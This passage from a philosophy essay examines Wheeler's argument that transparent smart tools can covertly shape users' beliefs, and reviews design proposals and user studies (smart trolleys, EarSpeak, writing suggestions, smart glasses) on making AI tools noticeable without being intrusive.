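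An earlier study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), gives Wheeler less support. In it, people wrote film reviews with the help of a biased system. Those whose opinion of the film matched the bias did not realise that the system was biased, while those whose opinion matched it less well did notice. Wheeler needs nearly the reverse, that users fail to notice when the tool's classification differs from their own. But people can notice a run of negative suggestions and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One writer explained the suggestions by saying that "the system knew [the movie] was bad", and constant negative suggestions led at least one writer to take a harsher view.

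Expertise does not seem to protect people either. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 specialists in causal inference data to analyse with an AI coding agent, and asked them for a policy recommendation. For each of four analytical decisions, and for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists did not know this. On the analytical decisions they went with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

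People who justify a choice usually give their reasons and not where they got them, so the 15% figure does not prove that the others were unaware of the agent's influence. Both options were defensible, so no one made a mistake by going along with the agent. Still, coin flips settled most of the analysis, and the specialists' accounts often did not show the agent's part in it. The specialists were openly working with the agent throughout, so transparency cannot explain this result.

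### Too fast to notice

Mark Hansen gave a different reason why technology escapes notice in his 2015 book *Feed-Forward*. As Wheeler presents Hansen's view, twenty-first-century media steer people's decisions without their being aware of it, because these media work mainly by machines communicating with other machines, on timescales too short for anyone to experience. An expert would miss these operations as completely as a novice. Hansen responds by drawing on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead to rethink consciousness itself. Wheeler doesn't need to go that far, because a user can start noticing again what she has stopped noticing through practice.

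Both explanations could be true of the same device. No shopper could follow the calculations inside the trolley's network, but the display can stay green for as long as she wants to look at it, and Wheeler's argument only requires her to notice the result it shows.

Hansen's explanation is stronger when a device acts without presenting any verdict, such as the trolley's green light. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo discuss such a case, which Pérez-Verdugo introduced in 2022. A smart racket adjusts its player's movements to improve her game. Her actions feel uninterrupted to her, but the racket is anticipating her strokes and altering them on a scale she is not fully aware of.

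### Whose classifications they are

The racket example is also relevant to the last step of Wheeler's argument, from the tool's classifications to the user's beliefs. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that when an AI tool becomes transparent, we can't infer that it is carrying out its user's intentions. That inference is natural with a hammer, which has no purposes of its own. The racket may feel just as seamless, but it intervenes in the stroke as well as responding to the player. If a badly trained racket keeps sending her shots to the wrong corner, the feeling of flow is no reason to say that she was aiming there.

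Wheeler claims that if a transparent network is part of a person's mind, its classifications are among her unconscious beliefs. People could then judge her for them as they would for any other unconscious belief. For example, a manager might wear smart glasses that label job applicants from one group as slightly less trustworthy. If the glasses are part of her mind, she has acquired a prejudice by putting them on.

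That does not follow automatically, even if the glasses are part of her mind. Part of a person's mind can represent things in a way that she does not believe. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Her visual system is part of her mind, but she believes the lines are equal. Wheeler can reply that the glasses guide what the manager does, as beliefs do. But a label that she would reject as soon as she thought about it is at best a doubtful example of a belief.

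Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo begin with a case that suggests a different test. Someone trying to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing can't find the right word, and a colleague suggests "abstruse". She already held the opinion, and she makes the word hers by accepting it. If that is how an outside contribution becomes a person's own, then a suggestion she notices and accepts is more plausibly hers than a classification she doesn't notice, which is almost the opposite of what Wheeler's last step suggests.

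Even if the classifications were her beliefs, she might not be to blame for them. Telakivi and colleagues say that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in the light of moral reasons and act on the result, and that AI can help or hinder this. In one of their imaginary cases, Riku has trouble reading other people's emotions. A smart helmet detects them for him, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations he could not understand before. In another, Jari buys a memory aid that sometimes gives him memories of events that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. They conclude that the device undermines Jari's status as a moral agent. His false memories resemble Wheeler's divergent classifications, but they help to excuse him.

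Responsibility also probably does not depend on where the mind stops. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), who think that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether a device is part of the mind or only affects it. Some philosophers prefer the extended mind view on moral grounds because they consider it more inclusive. Their critics answer that we can address the moral problems directly, without deciding what a mind is made of. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish the parts of a person's cognitive machinery from the parts of the person as an agent. On that distinction, the manager's glasses might be part of her cognitive machinery and still be manipulating her.

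Telakivi and colleagues hold that whether a user is to blame depends partly on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks, and that sometimes the designer is responsible. A manager who bought the glasses knowing that they misjudged people would be to blame for relying on them, whether or not the glasses were part of her mind.

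## Designing smart tools that are noticed without getting in the way

A manager whose smart glasses misjudge people may wear them for years without finding out, and she cannot refuse to rely on them until she knows. Wheeler therefore suggests that designers, too, should change their approach and stop trying to make every smart tool disappear in use, although many of them regard disappearance as a sign of good work.

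### The invisible doorknob

The philosopher Alva Noë illustrated this ideal in 2015 with a doorknob. People don't ask what a good doorknob is when they face one, and "if you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design". Steve Krug called his influential book on web design *Don't Make Me Think*. Wheeler also cites Thomas Wendt, who observed that interface designers tend to associate invisible interfaces with efficiency and visible ones with clumsiness.

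The ideal of transparency makes sense for doorknobs, since attending to the knob distracts from whatever is behind the door. Wheeler is happy for many tools to stay transparent, especially "dumb" ones. A hammer doesn't classify things, so it can't misclassify them while the carpenter's attention is elsewhere. His proposal applies to tools that classify and advise, and he wants even these to draw attention only sometimes.

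### Conversation, muzak and music

One alternative is to make the tool as noticeable as another person. Usman Haque, the architect whose experimental structure sorted its occupants into unfamiliar categories, wanted people to shape intelligent buildings by having "conversations" with them. The occupants could then compare their own idea of a space with the machine's model of it. Suppose a building's network grouped people who were reading with people who were dozing, because both sit still. A reader would discover this when the system offered to dim the lights, and she could object.

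Wheeler doubts that people usually want this much dialogue with their technology, because it can lead to misunderstanding and argument. For example, a shopper who had to discuss every packet of crisps with a smart trolley would soon go back to using a basket.

Wheeler looks for a middle ground between tools that go unnoticed and tools that get in the way, and explains it with a story from David Byrne's book *How Music Works*. Workplace studies in the 1930s had found that American workers were alert at some times of day and sluggish at others. The Muzak Corporation offered employers recorded music to even this out, calm when workers had energy and slightly livelier when they flagged. It flattened the highs, lows and jumps in volume. Muzak's Bing Muscio described the result as music to be heard but not listened to. Ordinary music does attract attention, and nothing has gone wrong when it does.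 Wheeler wants smart tools to resemble ordinary music in this respect, so that they "disrupt transparency without disrupting the skilled use of that technology".

The muzak story illustrates the problem better than the solution. Workers could hear the music but might not have realised that someone had chosen it to keep them working, and they could not have learned this by listening closely. In the same way, a user can notice a smart tool but miss how it steers her, unless she has something to compare it with, such as an opinion of her own.

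Wheeler also offers two everyday models, road signs and the directions that map apps speak aloud. Both enter a driver's awareness without interrupting her driving, so she can question them. But she may still not do so, like the taxi driver described by Telakivi and colleagues, who follows a navigation app without question.

### Why signs

In his later paper, Wheeler uses Heidegger's account of signs to develop this middle course. To someone who knows the local weather, a south wind is a sign of rain, and it makes her aware that she will have to use other skills to deal with the rain. A road sign for Edinburgh Castle works the same way. It shows a driver that the castle is down a road to the right and makes her aware that she needs to turn. Wheeler describes signs as "poised for critical assessment", so if this one conflicts with where she thought the castle was, she can notice the conflict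 and decide what to do.

This works for a driver who already has some idea where the castle is. But visitors, who need signs most, can't check the sign against what they already know. A shopper who uses the trolley display because she knows little about nutrition has the same problem.

Wheeler raises another difficulty. Engineers understand the algorithms that train deep networks, but often cannot explain why a trained network classifies something as it does. Designers may therefore be unable to build an interface that lets users examine the network's reasoning. Wheeler sets this problem aside, and his proposal does not depend on solving it. A user can disagree with a verdict that comes without reasons, just as a driver can disagree with an unexplained road sign. She then knows that her judgment differs from the tool's verdict, but not which is right. If the tool usually does better than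 she does, she may defer to it, and sometimes she should.

### Charts and food miles

Wheeler relies on two pieces of research about real users. The first is *Do Make me Think!* (Reicherts and Rogers, 2020), a four-page conference paper whose title is a play on Krug's. It concerns Tableau, a program that lets people without specialist knowledge turn complex data into charts in a few clicks. Tableau will draw any type of chart that fits the data, so a novice may not know which one would be most informative.

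Reicherts and Rogers added a conversational interface that prompted and guided people in choosing. Participants believed the system was autonomous, but a hidden person was operating it, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". The researchers concluded that graphical interfaces suit people who know the task or what they are looking for, while conversational interfaces suit problems that are new to the user, badly defined or exploratory.

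Wheeler infers that intrusion can be good design, because the prompts plausibly work by interrupting the user's smooth clicking. They might also work just by containing good advice, which in this case came from a human. Wheeler recognises a difficulty with his conclusion. If transparent interfaces are best for familiar tasks, designers have a reason to keep using them for those tasks, but that is also where practised users are least likely to notice a network's divergent classifications. He calls this combination "a perfect storm", and he expects demands for more intrusive interfaces to go unheeded because of deep learning's success.

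The second piece of research took place in supermarkets, where people usually shop in a hurry and without much thought. In *Nudging the trolley in the supermarket*, Todd, Rogers and Payne (2011) warned that too much product information can distract or overwhelm shoppers. Kalnikaitė, Rogers and colleagues (2011), in *How to Nudge In Situ*, presented a minimal display that clips onto any trolley. In the 2013 study that Wheeler uses, scanning a product's barcode turns on a row of lights. The number of lights shows how far the food has travelled, and their colour shows whether it is organic. An emoticon compares the shopper's choices with a social norm, such as what other shoppers do about food miles.

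Shoppers found the device intuitive. They said it did not disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. They scanned more alternatives when the emoticon was neutral or negative than when it was positive. Wheeler thinks the slowdown shows that the display was open to checking, and concludes that it was neither transparent nor intrusive.

These results suggest that designers can make a display that people notice and don't mind, but they don't show anyone checking whether it is right. A shopper who sees an unhappy face and scans three more brands has accepted the rating and is looking for a happier face. The extra scanning could explain why she is slower. She also probably doesn't know how far a tin of tomatoes has travelled, so she has no opinion of her own to compare with the lights. A better test would make the display wrong about products that shoppers know well and count how often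 they objected.

An earlier study, *Ambient influence* (2010), is less encouraging. It tested whether "twinkly lights" and abstract displays could change what people did in an everyday setting. People said they were not aware of changing their behaviour, but logged data showed that it had changed significantly, so people can evidently live with a display and be wrong about its effect on them. The researchers left open whether such displays influence people consciously or unconsciously.

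### Transparent tools with a safety catch

The most direct reply to Wheeler is *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* (2024) by Naeem and Hauser, who also defended a revised transparency condition. They argue that people can use AI transparently and still be protected from its errors. Their main example is an imaginary earpiece called EarSpeak, which names the objects in front of its wearer. Its imagined user, Saira, is blind and has used it for a year. She no longer notices it describing things, and is simply aware that there is a door ahead.

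Their first argument is that bad tools rarely become transparent. Amna has an early EarSpeak that doesn't alert her to closed doors, so she keeps bumping into them. She has to stay constantly attentive, so she can't use the device transparently. She might return it, or she might learn to rely on it only when it speaks and to draw no conclusions from its silence. In the second case, she would be using an unreliable device in a reliable way.

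Amna learns quickly because she sees her mistake as soon as she finds a door closed. In Wheeler's cases, mistakes are harder to notice. A shopper who buys the wrong crisps suffers no consequences that day, and a manager whose glasses give a good applicant a low rating may never see how well that applicant would have done. Tools like these can therefore be unreliable for a long time without their users noticing a problem.

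Naeem and Hauser's second argument is that a transparent tool can attract attention at the moment it fails. When Saira stands in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak says nothing, she realises that something is wrong with it. Similarly, someone who glimpses a lion in a dark city street does not believe her eyes. Naeem and Hauser say that a person has *epistemically integrated* a way of forming beliefs when it is reliable and she is in a position to notice if it becomes unreliable. They think the real danger is that a tool could be part of her mind without meeting this standard.

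A user can reach the standard in two ways. One is to learn how the tool works and when to trust it, as Saira, a computer engineer, can. The other is to use the tool alongside other sources of information for long enough to sense when something is wrong. The first is difficult when even engineers cannot explain the network, and the second is slow.

Both ways depend on *defeaters*, which are reasons to give up a belief. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. If a surgical AI suggests cutting a vein that a cardiologist knows she must handle with great care, her knowledge is a rebutting defeater. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the source, such as a flickering calculator screen. Naeem and Hauser therefore recommend that experts be the ones to use expert systems, that the public learn how AI fails, and that companies disclose how they built and trained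 their models. They also want tools to display confidence levels and make their failures obvious. It may be better for EarSpeak to shut down at the first sign of a fault than to keep producing output that could be wrong.

These are sensible recommendations, but reports of confidence and conspicuous failures help only when the system can detect a problem. A network that draws its categories in an unusual place may be working exactly as it was trained to, with high confidence, so the user gets no warning. Expertise may also protect people well from absurd advice but poorly from a steady push towards one of several reasonable answers. The causal inference specialists studied by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had no grounds for rebutting their AI agent, because every option it favoured was defensible.

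Naeem and Hauser concede that some errors are too subtle for anyone to detect during transparent use. As a precaution, they want AI systems that are prone to many such errors to be designed so that users notice them. Since subtle errors were Wheeler's main worry, the two sides are closer than they appear. They still disagree about how often the precaution is necessary, and nobody has good figures on how common subtle errors are in the tools people wear or carry.

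Naeem and Hauser also discuss road signs that someone has altered so slightly that only a computer vision system misreads them. A driver relying on such a system might get "right of way" instead of "stop", and either would be plausible at a junction. They answer that rare errors need not make the driver's method unreliable, and that laws against tampering can keep them rare. That seems right for sabotage, but such laws won't help when a network misclassifies an ordinary, unaltered packet of crisps.

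### Whether a sign could be part of the mind

Naeem and Hauser use EarSpeak, which talks to its wearer, as an example of a transparent tool, while Wheeler uses a map app that also talks to its user as an example of a noticeable one. The difference may come from how practised the user is. A beginner hears a voice and works out what it means, while a practised user hears that there is a door. Naeem and Hauser admit that nobody knows how much attention it takes to understand speech. If it takes too much, they would replace EarSpeak with a device that communicates by touch.

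Under Hauser and Naeem's revised condition, Saira might be able to repeat EarSpeak's last word and still be using it transparently, because she was using the information about the door. A driver can likewise take in "castle, next right" without thinking about the sign's lettering. So a sign-like tool might be part of its user's mind. An actual road sign probably wouldn't qualify, because it stays behind when the driver leaves, but glasses that displayed the same directions would go with her.

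This matters for Wheeler's 2019 conclusion that designing noticeable tools means designing for "a particular kind of embedded mind". His later paper is stronger because it argues for signs without relying on the extended mind.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Andy Clark (2025) instead emphasises our basic nature, which he argues is to build hybrid thinking systems that "fluidly incorporate non-biological resources". He says recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If people are as ready to absorb new tools as Clark thinks, designers who want a tool to stay noticeable will have to work against a strong tendency, which is a reason to save the effort for tools whose errors matter.

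### Chat, writing suggestions and smart glasses

Neither of Wheeler's papers discusses chat assistants built on large language models or the writing suggestions these models produce, so applying his proposal to them goes beyond what he says.

A chat assistant resembles Haque's conversational building. The user asks a question, reads the reply and knows that a machine wrote it. This makes the tool very noticeable, but it does not make the answers easy to check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared chat with graphical decision support in industrial tasks. It found that chat can make information easier to get, but may suit people less well as a task becomes more complex. A visual display may be better for comparing and verifying many options because it keeps several pieces of information in view at once. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) is more critical of chat, arguing that it does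 little to reduce how much the user must remember, whereas a good dashboard keeps the filter settings and the relationships in the data on the screen.

This complicates the lesson from Tableau. A conversation may help a novice decide what to look for, while a chart helps her check what she has found. An assistant that offered both would serve Wheeler's purpose better than one that offered only conversation.

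Users also differ in how much checking they are inclined to do. Evan Risko, who studies how people hand mental work over to outside aids, told TIME (2026) that people are beginning to hand over "the things we thought were cognitively ours". TIME reports a concern that the people best able to use AI as a "thought partner" without giving up their own thinking are experts and those who already enjoy thinking. A noticeable tool lets everyone question it, but these two groups are the most likely to do so.

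Writing suggestions seem to be a good example of Wheeler's middle course, because the writer sees each suggestion, accepts or ignores it, and carries on. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this process "midtended", because it falls between creating something by one's own intention and extending one's mind with a tool. Yet in experiments by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes even though people could see them. These experiments are the closest to a direct test of sign-like AI, and their results count against Wheeler. Checking suggestions one at a time may not reveal a bias across the whole series.

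Smart glasses are the nearest match for the head-mounted display that Wheeler imagined. The manager's glasses could show their labels in a distinctive colour, so that she always knew which judgements came from the device. A more effective design might hold back each label until she had recorded her own impression of the applicant. In the experiment with happy and sad faces, people who judged first mostly kept their own answers, presumably including some wrong ones. Judging first would still give the manager something to compare with the label, which a distinctive colour would not. She would have to do the work the glasses were supposed to save her, however, so the design makes sense for hiring but not for choosing crisps.

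Where designers add the extra effort also matters. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on AI in nursing, objects to systems that make nurses justify every disagreement with the machine, since agreeing then takes less effort. It recommends recording disagreements and using them to improve the system, and designing alerts to show why they went off, which variables were involved and how uncertain they are. The advice about disagreements seems easier to follow than the advice about alerts, because an accurate account of why a deep network raised an alert may not be available.

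### When the sign becomes familiar

Wheeler wants smart tools to be noticeable without disturbing skilled use, but it is not obvious what would keep them noticeable once users get used to them. A commuter, for example, hardly reads the signs on a road she drives every day. Similarly, the trolley display might stop slowing shoppers down after a year, which would be a bad sign by Wheeler's own reasoning.

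A designer could try to prevent this by making the signal rare. The trolley could learn how its owner classifies food and light up only when the network's classification differed from the one she would probably give. The light would then draw her attention to those differences, and she would be less likely to get used to it. But the trolley would have to predict her judgement correctly, and she might treat an unlit display as agreement, much as EarSpeak's first users took its silence to mean that no door was in the way.
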